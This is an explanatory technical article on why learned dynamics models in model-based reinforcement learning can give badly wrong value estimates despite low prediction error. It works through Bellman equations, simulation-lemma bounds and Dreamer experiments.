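# Why learned dynamics models go wrong where value depends on them

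## How does a learned dynamics model produce a value estimate?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward instead of from examples of the right answer. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also has a learned dynamics model, which is a function fitted to recorded experience that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. The agent can use this model to simulate behaviour and estimate how much reward it would earn, which matters when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Human evaluators can use a model in the same way to test a finished agent before deploying it. Many researchers call learned dynamics models world models, though that term also has wider uses. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *A Definition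 and Roadmap for World Models* that the field has no consensus on what it means.

A model can predict well on average and still give a badly wrong estimate of the reward.

### States, rewards and value

The environment is the true system in which the agent acts, such as a warehouse floor or a video game. At each step it is in some state, a description of everything that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may include randomness.

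The value of a state is the sum of discounted future rewards that the agent can expect when it follows a given policy from that state. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that count, or 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that a state can have a low immediate reward and still have a high value, because it usually leads to states with higher rewards.

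Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. Five cells stand in a column. The top and bottom cells are exits, where the episode ends, and the three between them are numbered 1 to 3 from top to bottom. The agent can move up or down one cell. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom exit and 0 otherwise. Under the policy "always move down" with γ = 0.9, cell 3 has a value of 1 because the reward comes on the next step. Cell 2 has a value of 0.9 because the reward comes one step later, and cell 1 has a value of 0.81 because it comes two steps later.

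The same numbers follow from a rule that looks only one step ahead, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, and E averages over the actions the policy may choose and the next states that may follow. For cell 1 the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. V(s′) already accounts for everything after the next step, so finding a value doesn't require working through every later step. With finitely many states, the Bellman equations for a fixed policy are linear, one per state, and a computer can solve them directly.

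Solving the Bellman equation with the learned model's transition probabilities in place of the environment's gives the policy's value inside the model. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines the value evaluation error as the largest gap, over all states, between this value and the policy's true value. Theorems bound this error in terms of the model's prediction error.

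An agent can also estimate value without a dynamics model by using a critic, a learned function that takes a state (or a state and an action) and outputs a value. The critic is trained on rewards the agent has received. Luo and colleagues point out that a critic describes only one policy, whereas a dynamics model can in principle evaluate any policy. Murphy adds that a model can be trained on data without rewards and later used with any reward function. Both advantages depend on the model being accurate in the situations that matter under the new policy or reward.

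### How training fits the model

Each transition in the training data records that the agent was in state s, took action a, and ended up in s′. When there are few states, counting these transitions is enough to fit a model. If "down" from cell 3 led to the exit in nine of ten recorded tries, the model assigns that outcome a probability of 0.9. With enough tries of every action in every state, these estimates approach the true probabilities.

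Counting fails when the state is a camera image or the joint angles of a robot, since the agent almost never meets the same state twice. Practitioners then use a neural network, which generalises from the states it has seen to others like them. The simplest way to train it is by squared error. The network outputs a predicted next state, and training adjusts its parameters to shrink

‖predicted s′ − actual s′‖²

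averaged over the recorded transitions. In this expression the state is a list of numbers, and the double bars mean: take the difference in each number, square it, and add up. The difference between prediction and outcome, starting from a real state, is the one-step error.

A network that outputs a single next state cannot represent chance, so the usual alternative outputs a probability distribution over next states. Training maximises likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters to make the observed next states as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the average of −log p(s′ | s, a). Luo and colleagues write the objective as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The same parameters minimise both, because the extra term in the divergence depends only on the environment.

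Likelihood sounds like a different criterion from squared error, but for the commonest kind of model the difference is smaller than it looks. Let the network output a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ(s, a) and a fixed variance σ² in every coordinate. Taking the logarithm of the Gaussian formula gives

−log p(s′ | s, a) = ‖s′ − μ(s, a)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The constant and the factor 1/(2σ²) do not depend on the network's parameters, so the parameters that maximise the likelihood are those that minimise the squared error. If each coordinate has its own fixed variance, each squared difference is divided by that variance, so errors in noisy coordinates count for less. If the network also learns the variances, it can reduce the penalty on a coordinate it predicts poorly by increasing that coordinate's variance, but the loss then includes a term that grows with the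 variance.

None of these versions of the loss includes the reward or the value function. A coordinate's weight in the loss depends on its numerical scale and noise, and a state's weight depends on how often the policy that collected the data visited it.

### Where the model enters the estimate

A rollout is a trajectory made by feeding the model's predictions back into it. From a starting state, the policy selects an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the predicted state becomes the input for the next step. Algorithms differ mainly in how many steps they roll out and how they use the result.

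Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, uses the model to generate extra training data. In the version that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the agent keeps a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, the agent moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next action a′. It then updates the model on the same transition. Finally, it makes n further updates to Q, each time picking a remembered state and action and using the model to predict the reward and next state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Sutton acknowledged that the model would often be incorrect, but argued that planning still helps as long as synthetic experience is much easier to obtain than real experience.

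Training Q on predicted transitions carried little risk in the original setting. As Murphy notes, the first Dyna assumed a deterministic environment and stored its model as a table, so a one-step prediction from a remembered state just repeats the stored transition. The risk is greater with neural network models because they generalise beyond their data. The update to Q treats predicted and real transitions alike, so a single persistent model error can push the critic in the wrong direction many times between two real steps.

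A value expansion relies on the model for a few steps and on the critic after that. With three steps the estimate is

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ V(s₃)

where the model predicts the three rewards and the state s₃, and V is the critic. Murphy gives the same formula for real trajectories under the name n-step return. The hope behind the expansion is that a few good predictions will make up for a poor critic. In the five-cell column, suppose the critic is untrained and outputs 0.5 for each of the three middle cells, while the model is perfect. From cell 1, where the true value is 0.81, a one-step expansion gives 0.45 and a two-step expansion gives 0.405, which is slightly worse. The three-step expansion reaches the exit and gives exactly 0.81. Longer expansions take weight off the critic and put it on the model.

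The third use is to score a whole policy or plan. A policy's score is its average discounted reward over many rollouts in the model. To choose a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, the agent can generate random candidates, run each one through the model, take the first action of the best, and then plan again from the state it reaches. Gammelli and colleagues describe a more careful variant, which draws several models that all plausibly fit the data and averages each plan's score across them. Scoring depends on the model more than the other two uses do, because a Dyna update can start from a real state and go one step, while most of the states in a long rollout are produced by the model itself, so errors can compound.

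### Accurate on average, wrong about value

The five-cell column also shows that a more accurate model can give a worse value estimate. As a contrived example, suppose a policy that mostly moved up collected 1,000 transitions, of which 600 are upward moves and only ten record the step from cell 3 to the bottom exit. One model predicts the other 990 correctly, but it predicts that an agent moving down from cell 3 stays where it is. The model is 99% accurate, yet in it the policy "always move down" never reaches the reward, so the policy's estimated value from cell 1 is 0 instead of 0.81. A second model gets every downward move right and every upward move wrong. It is only 40% accurate, but its value estimate for the same policy is exactly correct.

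Given ten clean examples, a table of counts would not make the first model's mistake, but a neural network that fits thousands of patterns at once might. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem and found that the likelihood of one-step predictions does not always correlate with performance on the control task. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed later work and made the stronger claim that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the resulting actions. Both statements concern actions rather than value estimates. The difference matters because a model that overrates every plan by the same amount gives wrong values but still leads to the right plan.

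Three different claims could explain a bad value estimate from an accurate model, and discussions of the subject easily run them together.

The first claim is that the same error changes the value estimate more in some places than in others. If a model moves a tenth of the probability of "down" in cell 3 from the exit to a dead end worth nothing, the estimated value of cell 3 falls from 1 to 0.9. If the model moves that tenth to staying in cell 3 instead, the agent tries again, and the value falls only to about 0.989. The two errors in probability are the same size, but the first lowers the value about nine times as much. The same error in an upward move has no effect on this policy's estimated value. Testing the claim doesn't require a trained model, only placing errors of equal size in different spots and recording how far the value moves. The Bellman equation makes some unevenness almost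 inevitable, so the useful evidence is about how uneven realistic tasks are.

The claim about size is that trained models make larger errors where errors matter most. The arithmetic above doesn't imply this. One reason to suspect it is the Physical Intelligence Team's point that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. Testing it would require comparing one-step errors on consequential and ordinary transitions, using real transitions held out from training. The error measure must leave value out, or a difference in weight will look like a difference in size. It also helps to compare transitions that were equally common in training, to separate events that are hard to predict from events the model has rarely seen. More data would fix only the second problem.

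Selection is the claim that optimisation steers towards the model's errors. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, and also the opposite case, an agent whose behaviour never exposes a poor model's faults. Selection can occur even if both of the other claims are false. If 100 plans are all worth 0.5, and the model misjudges each one by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the plan with the highest score will appear to be worth about 0.75, even though the errors are no larger for good plans than for bad ones. The test is to freeze one model and compare its errors on policies optimised against it with its errors on policies chosen some other way. If selection is at work, the errors should be larger and optimistic for the optimised policies, and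 the gap should widen as the search becomes more intensive.

A robot that plans well in its model and then fails on the factory floor is compatible with all three.

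## How much value error can a given model error cause?

An exact formula gives the gap between a fixed policy's value in the model and its true value. It follows from the Bellman equation in a few lines, and the best-known theorems on the subject bound this gap in the worst case.

### The value-error identity

Let P be the environment's transition probabilities and P̂ the model's, and let V and V̂ be the values of the same policy in each. Suppose for now that the model has the rewards right. The two Bellman equations are

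V(s) = E[ r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V̂(s) = E[ r + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) ]

where the sums run over next states s′ and E averages over the policy's actions. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the reward. What remains still mixes two mistakes, since both the probabilities and the values of the next states are wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, separate them by adding and subtracting Σ P V̂, which gives

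V̂(s) − V(s) = E[ γ e(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (V̂(s′) − V(s′)) ]

e(s, a) = Σ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V̂(s′)

The value-relevant error e(s, a) is the amount by which the model's wrong probabilities change the expected value of the next state. The equation for V̂ − V is a Bellman equation with γe in place of the reward. So the value error is a discounted sum of the value-relevant errors at the states and actions the agent would meet in the environment, just as a value is a discounted sum of rewards.

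The sum becomes an average with the help of the occupancy, d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). This is how often the policy visits each state and action in the environment, with later visits discounted, and the factor 1−γ makes the numbers add up to 1. From a given starting state,

V̂ − V = γ/(1−γ) × Σ d(s, a) e(s, a)

Jiang (2024) states the identity with the same factor in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Dann and colleagues leave 1−γ out of the occupancy, so their version has only γ in front.

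If the model also mispredicts rewards, the sum must also include the reward error. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) use this version in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*. Each visit contributes the reward error plus γe, and the factor in front is 1/(1−γ). The five-cell column requires this version because its reward depends on which cell the agent enters. Moving a tenth of the probability away from the exit lowers the expected reward in cell 3 by 0.1, wherever that tenth goes. If it goes to staying in cell 3, the chance to try again is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.989 = 0.089, which leaves a loss of only 0.011.

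The identity pairs the environment's occupancy with the model's value function. Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning give a mirror version that pairs the model's occupancy with the true value function. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) also averages over the model's occupancy in its error bound. An evaluator can sample the model's occupancy without using the environment, but the mirror version also requires the true value function, which is unknown. Neither version lets an evaluator compute the value error from the model alone.

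### Which errors are expensive

Suppose the model wrongly moves probability m from a next state with value v₁ to one with value v₂. The value-relevant error is then m(v₂ − v₁). If the two states have equal value, the mistake causes no value error, however different the states look. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background of a scene. A model that leaves out the static predicts observations badly but can still evaluate every policy perfectly.

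The other factor is the occupancy, which gives more weight to errors at states the policy visits often. An error at a state the policy never reaches has no direct weight, but it can still have an effect through V̂ if the model wrongly predicts that the agent will reach that state. This can't happen if the model is right about every state and action the policy visits in the real environment, which is why the 40% accurate model of the five-cell column gave the exact value.

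*Memphis* (2026), a case study of a simulated task for AI agents, uses a bound on value error to justify building the simulator around a model's own real-world attempt. In this bound, errors count in proportion to how often the agent reaches the situation where they occur. The study does not estimate the one-step errors, so the bound gives no numerical limit on how far a score could be off.

Value-relevant errors can be positive or negative, so overestimates in one place can offset underestimates in another. A correct value estimate is therefore weak evidence of a correct model. If a model's error shifts two policies' values by the same amount, it also cancels when those values are compared. Ariq and Ahmad tested how well a model ranks policies by scoring 45 of them on each of two simulated locomotion tasks. On the walking task, the best true return was 171.0, while the model's highest estimate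 was 136.5. The model still ordered roughly nine in ten pairs of policies correctly, judging by the rank correlation of 0.800. Both tasks are standard benchmarks with smooth scoring, so the result shows that cancellation can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

### The simulation lemma

Usually nobody knows where a model's errors lie, and theorists then assume the worst. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every state, add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of all next states, and suppose that the total never exceeds ε_T. Moving 1% of the probability from one state to another gives a total of 0.02, because 1% is missing in one place and surplus in the other. The simulation lemma then states that

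|V̂ − V| ≤ γ ε_T / (2(1−γ)²)

with a further ε_R/(1−γ) if predicted rewards can be off by up to ε_R.

The lemma follows from the identity. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so misplacing a probability of ε_T/2 can change the expected value of the next state by at most (ε_T/2)/(1−γ). Multiplying by γ/(1−γ) gives the bound. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice because it determines both how much a single error can change the value and how many steps the error can effectively occur on.

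Luo and colleagues credit the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Kearns and Singh wanted exploration algorithms that provably reach near-optimal reward within a reasonable number of actions. The lemma let them work out how accurate a model has to be, and so how often the agent must try each action. They assumed a finite set of states that the agent can observe directly, and left function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work. Their condition also differed slightly from the modern one, because it limited the error in each transition probability instead of the total for a state.

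Luo and colleagues say the bound grows quadratically with the effective horizon, while Jiang says it grows linearly, but they differ only in the units they use. With rewards capped at 1, a longer horizon raises both the largest possible value and the number of chances to go wrong, so the bound grows quadratically in absolute terms but linearly as a fraction of the largest possible value. Jiang adds that almost every algorithm that learns from one-step transitions, including many that use a critic and no model, has at least linear growth, so the lemma gives no reason to think models are worse than critics in this respect.

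### A 1% leak

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a two-state environment to show how loose the classical bound can be. State A gives a reward of 1 on every step, state B gives 0, and neither state leads to the other. With γ = 0.99, A has a value of 100.

Now suppose the model is perfect except that, on each step, it moves the agent from A to B with a probability of 1%. The value of A in the model is

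1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3

With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that gives the correct next state a probability of 99% loses half the value. Lobel and Parr explain this loss as extra discounting. The missing 1% lowers the discount factor to 0.9801, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

The identity gives the same result. In the environment, the agent never leaves A, so all the occupancy is at A. The value-relevant error at A is 0.01 × (0 − 50.25), or about −0.5025, and multiplying by 0.99/0.01 = 99 gives a value error of −49.7.

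With ε_T = 0.02, the classical bound on the error is 99, about twice the actual error. For a leak of 2%, the bound is 198, although the actual error is 66.4 and no value in this environment can exceed 100.

The classical bound is too large because it adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step. Its value of 99 is the total discounted reward that would be lost if t% of the probability were in the wrong state after t steps, which would mean 200% by step 200. But the agent can only leave A if it is still there, which has probability 0.99ᵗ after t steps. The misplaced share is therefore 63% after 100 steps and 87% after 200, and it never exceeds 100%.

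Lobel and Parr prove that this holds generally. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the probability that was still in the right place stays there. Summing over steps gives

|V̂ − V| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

If the model's rewards can also be off by ε_R, the numerator of the second fraction becomes 1 − ε_R. For the 1% leak, the formula gives 49.7, which is the exact error, so no smaller bound can be correct without further information. For small errors, the classical bound is nearly as good. With a leak of 0.01%, the classical bound is 0.99 and the tight bound is 0.98. The classical bound becomes much looser than the tight one once the leak per step is no longer small compared with 1−γ, which happens at smaller leaks when the horizon is long.

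Both bounds also limit the loss from using the model to choose a policy. If an agent adopts the policy with the highest value in the model, that policy's true value is at most twice the bound below the best policy's, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value by up to the bound and overestimate the chosen policy's by as much.

### The same leak without the cost

Even a tight bound describes only the worst case, and in the two-state example the leak goes to the worst possible state. Suppose the leak instead goes to another state that gives a constant reward forever. The model error and both bounds are the same in every row below.

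| Reward per step after the leak | Value after the leak | Model's value for A | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.3 | −49.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75.1 | −24.9 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95.0 | −5.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The likelihood loss at A is also the same in every case, at −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per transition. A model that halves the value therefore has the same loss and the same total error in probability as one that gets the value exactly right.

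Bounds stated in terms of the training loss are looser still. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that uses the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on the training data, which is much closer to what training minimises than a maximum over all states. When γ = 0.99 and the evaluated policy is the one that collected the data (the most favourable case), the bound falls below 100, the largest possible error, only if the average divergence is under about 0.00005. The 1% leak has a divergence of about 0.01, roughly 200 times that threshold. Part of the looseness comes from a square root in the conversion from divergence to misplaced probability, which Dann and colleagues discuss at length. A divergence of 0.01 is compatible with misplacing up to 7% of the probability, so the bound must allow for that much, even though the leak misplaces only 1%.

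### When states are continuous

Many learned models predict a single next state made up of positions, angles or pixels. Misplaced probability is a useless measure of error for these models, because a prediction that is even slightly off puts all of its probability in the wrong place. Then ε_T is 2, and even the tight bound allows an error of 99 out of 100. Jiang argues that the reassuring theory so often fails to apply to deep reinforcement learning because squared error can be tiny while the quantity in the lemma is at its maximum.

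The identity still works in this setting. For deterministic dynamics, the value-relevant error is simply the value of the predicted next state minus the value of the true one. If the prediction is off by a small vector δ, then

cost of the error at that step ≈ γ ∇V̂(s′) · δ

where ∇V̂ is the value gradient, a list of how steeply the model's value function changes with each coordinate of the state. The dot means: multiply each coordinate's error by its slope, and add up.

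Suppose a robot is driving along a ledge, and its value changes by 0.5 per metre along the path and by 50 per metre towards the drop. A 2 cm prediction error along the path causes a value error of about 0.01. The same prediction error towards the drop causes a value error of about 1, although the squared prediction error is the same. Errors at right angles to the gradient cause no value error to first order, just as errors between states of equal value cause none in the discrete case. The gradient is therefore a natural measure of sensitivity, and some training losses use it as a weight.

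The gradient of the value function is a reliable measure of how much value error a model error causes only where the function is nearly linear over the length of the error. At a ledge, for example, the value may drop from 80 to 0 within a millimetre. The gradient on either side of the drop can be close to zero, but a one-millimetre error across it still causes a value error of 80.

### When small squared error is enough

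A condition that rules out such jumps makes squared error safe. The model's value function is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two states,

|V̂(s) − V̂(s̃)| ≤ L ‖s − s̃‖

In words, its slope never exceeds L in any direction. Jiang shows that the value-relevant error is then at most L times the distance between the predicted and true next states. Combined with the identity, this gives

|V̂ − V| ≤ γL/(1−γ) × average one-step distance

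with the average taken over the policy's occupancy. An average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance, so a small squared error does imply a small value error. With γ = 0.99 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the value error is at most about 1 if L is 1, and at most about 50 if L is 50. Linear control problems with quadratic costs are Jiang's example of a case where this works. Their value functions are quadratic in the state, so they have no jumps.

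For stochastic environments, Jiang and Dann and colleagues replace the distance between two states with the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a measure of how much probability is misplaced, it is small when the model puts the probability in nearly the right place.

A low training loss does not ensure that the condition holds, because the loss averages over the training data, while the bound averages over the states and actions the evaluated policy visits. If the policy visits each state-action pair at most κ times as often as it occurs in the data, the average distance under the policy is at most κ times the average in the data. If the policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data, no finite κ exists and, as Dann and colleagues point out, the guarantee does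 not apply.

Whether L is small depends on the task. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a sufficient condition for deterministic environments. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be the steepest slopes of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. Two states that start close together can be up to L_f(1 + L_π) times as far apart one step later, counting the policy's own reaction to the difference. The condition is

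γ L_f (1 + L_π) < 1

so that discounting shrinks differences faster than the dynamics can stretch them. Their bound then implies a slope for the value function of at most

L = L_r (1 + L_π) / (1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))

This condition is strict at γ = 0.99, because nearby states can separate by only about 1% per step. The slope L also rises steeply near that limit. With L_r(1 + L_π) set to 1, L is about 9 when differences between states shrink by 10% per step, 100 when they stay constant, and 10,000 when they grow by 1%. A walking robot that might trip is well outside this range, because its nearby states can separate much faster than 1% per step.

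Timor and colleagues checked their bound on 525 small test problems, some synthetic and some from linear control, and it held in every one. But it was very loose, with a median overestimate of the actual error of about 29-fold on the linear control problems and 286-fold on the synthetic ones. It was almost exact in a few cases, so the looseness comes from typical problems rather than a flaw in the proof. They leave open what happens when the condition fails. This approach then offers no guarantee, but value isn't necessarily sensitive, since a task with a constant reward has a flat value function however chaotic its dynamics are.

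### Where the errors are

Replacing every slope by the maximum L hides the question of whether large errors and steep slopes occur in the same states. Suppose that every prediction error points in the direction that lowers the value, so that nothing cancels. The value error is then approximately γ/(1−γ) times the average of slope × error size over the policy's occupancy, and

average (slope × size) = average slope × average size + covariance

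The covariance is positive if the model's errors are larger where value is steeper, and negative if they are larger where value is flatter.

The covariance between slope and error can matter more than everything else in the formula. For example, a policy might spend 1% of its occupancy in states where the slope is 50 and the rest in states where it is 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and the same average one-step prediction error of 0.01 in each case, the value error is about 1 if the prediction errors are the same size everywhere, about 50 if they all fall in the steep states, and about 0.5 if none do.

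The Bellman equation determines how much weight the uneven slopes give to model errors. The covariance also depends on the size of those errors, and no theorem here determines even its sign. That depends on what the training loss penalizes, what the data contain and which transitions are hard to predict.

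## Why does ordinary training neglect the features that determine value?

When a model lacks the capacity to predict everything, training leaves errors where they add least to the loss. The loss takes no account of value, so the errors can easily fall on the one feature that determines value. Missing data and abrupt transitions can also cause errors in that feature, but limited capacity can cause them even when the data are plentiful and the dynamics are smooth.

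### A model that can predict only one of two features

Suppose a state has two independent features, x and y. The reward on each step is the new value of y, and x has no effect on anything. In the training data both features average zero, but x has a variance of 100 and y has a variance of 1. The current state and action fully determine the next values of both features, but the model has the capacity to predict only one and must output a constant for the other.

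The best constant is the average, and the expected squared error from always guessing the average is the variance. The two options therefore have these losses:

predict x and guess y: 0 + 1 = 1

predict y and guess x: 100 + 0 = 100

Training keeps x. The resulting model accounts for 99% of the variance in the next state, and all its remaining error is on y. A compromise doesn't help either. If the model is linear and stores a single number that mixes the two features, with θ as the angle between the mixture and x, the lowest loss it can reach is

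100 / (1 + 99 cos²θ)

This is smallest at θ = 0, where the stored number contains nothing about y.

With γ = 0.99, a policy that holds y at 2 has a value of 200. The model predicts y = 0 whatever the agent does, so it estimates this policy's value as 0. The model's estimate is correct on average for the policy that collected the data, because y averages zero under that policy. Checking the model against the data-collecting policy's average return would therefore not reveal the fault.

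Which feature training keeps depends on the units of measurement. If the engineers had recorded y in units 20 times smaller, its variance would have been 400 and training would have kept y. Practitioners often rescale every feature to a variance of 1, which removes the bias toward x but doesn't create one toward y. If one feature in 100 matters and the model can keep only 50, an arbitrary choice drops the important one half the time.

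Many models also predict the reward, which adds a loss term that depends on y. In this example, that term raises the loss for neglecting y from 1 to 2, still far below 100. The reward term would need a weight of more than 99 to change the outcome.

### Four pixels out of 7,056

In an image, a feature's share of the loss depends on how many pixels it affects and how much they change. A 2×2-pixel ball covers under 0.1% of an 84×84 frame. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball is white on black, erasing it adds 4 to the squared error summed over the frame. A brightness error of 2.4% in every pixel adds the same amount. In a game where the player has to hit the ball, erasing it removes most of the information about value, while the brightness error removes none.

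Drawing the ball in the wrong place adds 8 to the loss, because the four missing pixels and the four false ones both count. So when a model can't predict where the ball will go, leaving it out of the frame gives a lower loss than misplacing it.

A large area of the image affects what the state must encode only if its pixels vary. The network can learn a static background once and needs no information about it in the state. The ball may then be one of the largest remaining sources of error, so ordinary training can reduce the error substantially by predicting it. If the background moves, the ball accounts for a smaller share of the error, so training may neglect it.

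### Objective mismatch

Robotics researchers studied a version of this problem before most work on deep reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) considers a learner that picks the model with the lowest prediction error from a class that can't capture the true dynamics. Joseph and colleagues note that engineers may end up with such a class because they know too little about the domain or because they want a small model.

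Lambert and colleagues studied objective mismatch, the gap between training a model to predict and using it to choose actions. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to recorded transitions with the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour, but reward showed no clear trend with likelihood on data spread across the whole state space.

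Part of that result is unsurprising, because likelihood on broad data mostly measures accuracy in states the policy never visits, and errors in those states don't directly affect the policy's return.

Lambert and colleagues also tracked cartpole models during training on broad data. Reward peaked at a very different point in training from where error on held-out data was lowest. For models that predict a probability distribution, reward eventually fell even though held-out error was still slowly improving.

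In one experiment, researchers started with a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. With the altered model, the planner earned 98, and the likelihood was slightly higher than before. The result shows that likelihood alone can't be used to tell a harmful model from a good one, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a harmful model, since the researchers searched for one deliberately.

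These experiments show that a more accurate model does not always lead to higher reward, but they are weak evidence that training neglects important features because the network lacks room for them. Cartpole has only four state variables, which a modest network can easily represent.

Lambert and colleagues also weighted the loss so that cartpole transitions closer to an expert trajectory counted more. This improved the reward when training data were scarce. But it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance, and models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner sometimes strays from it. Later value-aware losses use the value function to set the weights.

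### Small targets

Image-based models offer a better test because they have to compress thousands of pixels. Much of the evidence concerns Dreamer, a series of agents that learn from simulated experience. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers, and the dynamics model predicts the next latent state. During training, a decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state. The loss combines the reconstruction error with terms for reward prediction and for how well the model predicts latent states. The policy and critic learn from rollouts of latent states, so neither can use information that the encoder has dropped.

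In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) trained Dreamer on two tasks in which the target location changed every episode. In one, a simulated arm had to bring its tip to the target, and in the other a robot had to move a cube there. The agent did much better when the target appeared as a marker in the image than when it received only the target's coordinates. Coordinates add at most three numbers to the loss, while a marker adds three colour values for every pixel it covers.

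To check that explanation, they varied the marker's size on the arm task. With markers under five pixels across, the model struggled to reconstruct the target's position and the arm didn't learn to reach it. With a single-pixel marker, the arm did as badly as with coordinates alone. The critic's value estimates also fell, correctly reflecting the policy's failure, so losing the target didn't inflate them.

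In a further experiment, Ferraro and colleagues kept the same architecture and multiplied the target's term in the loss by different coefficients. With very high coefficients, the model reconstructed the target accurately and the agent learned the task. This is some of the clearest evidence that the weighting was at fault, because the same network could represent the target once its term in the loss had enough weight. The best coefficient varied between environments, so they preferred to pass the target's position directly to the policy. That works when someone knows in advance which feature the model will fail to represent.

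Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022), in *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, found a similar failure in DreamerV2, an earlier version. DreamerV2 succeeded less than 20% of the time on a simulated task called Reach Target, which they traced to the model not capturing the target's position. Their own method succeeded more than 80% of the time. Across 50 robotic manipulation tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, it averaged 81.7% success, compared with 67.9% for DreamerV2.

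Seo and colleagues train the image encoder separately from the dynamics model. The encoder learns to reconstruct whole images from a random quarter of their intermediate features, and to predict the reward. A dynamics model then learns to predict the encoder's output. DreamerV2 also learns from rewards, so access to the reward can't explain the difference. But Seo and colleagues changed both the network's architecture and the training procedure, so the cause is harder to isolate than in the experiment with loss coefficients.

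### Moving backgrounds

Researchers can also leave the important object unchanged and add something irrelevant for the model to predict. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a geometric shape appears in front of a video frame chosen at random on every step. The agent's actions control the shape's form, size and colour, but its position is also random on every step, so the current position does not help predict the next one.

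They trained DreamerV3 in this environment and trained small networks, called probes, to read each attribute from its latent state. The probes identified the form (circle, triangle, square or pentagon) 69% of the time immediately after encoding. After 15 steps of rollout, their accuracy fell to 29%, barely above the 25% expected from chance. Yet the latent state recorded position, which was useless, very accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.006 compared with 0.071 for always guessing the centre.

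This resembles the two-feature example, but in a real network. Moving an object changes many pixels, while turning a circle into a pentagon changes only those near its edge. Colour affects every pixel of the object, which may be why the probes could still read it almost perfectly after 15 steps. Zhang and colleagues report that DreamerV3 can encode form, size and colour perfectly when the background is plain and the position is fixed, so these attributes are not too difficult to encode. But the rewards in this environment are random, so the experiment tests whether the model keeps controllable features, not whether it estimates value correctly.

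The same team measured performance on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems with a maximum return of about 1,000. They replaced the usual background with video frames, either in order or drawn at random. STARWM, their modified version of DreamerV3, is designed to keep the background out of the latent state.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | DreamerV3, video in order | DreamerV3, random frames | STARWM, video in order | STARWM, random frames |
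|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 954 | 327 | 517 | 905 | 851 |
| Walker Run | 750 | 95 | 191 | 379 | 435 |
| Cheetah Run | 895 | 73 | 213 | 453 | 469 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 840 | 160 | 144 | 309 | 563 |
| Finger Spin | 555 | 218 | 391 | 465 | 414 |
| Ball-in-cup Catch | 965 | 118 | 23 | 114 | 98 |

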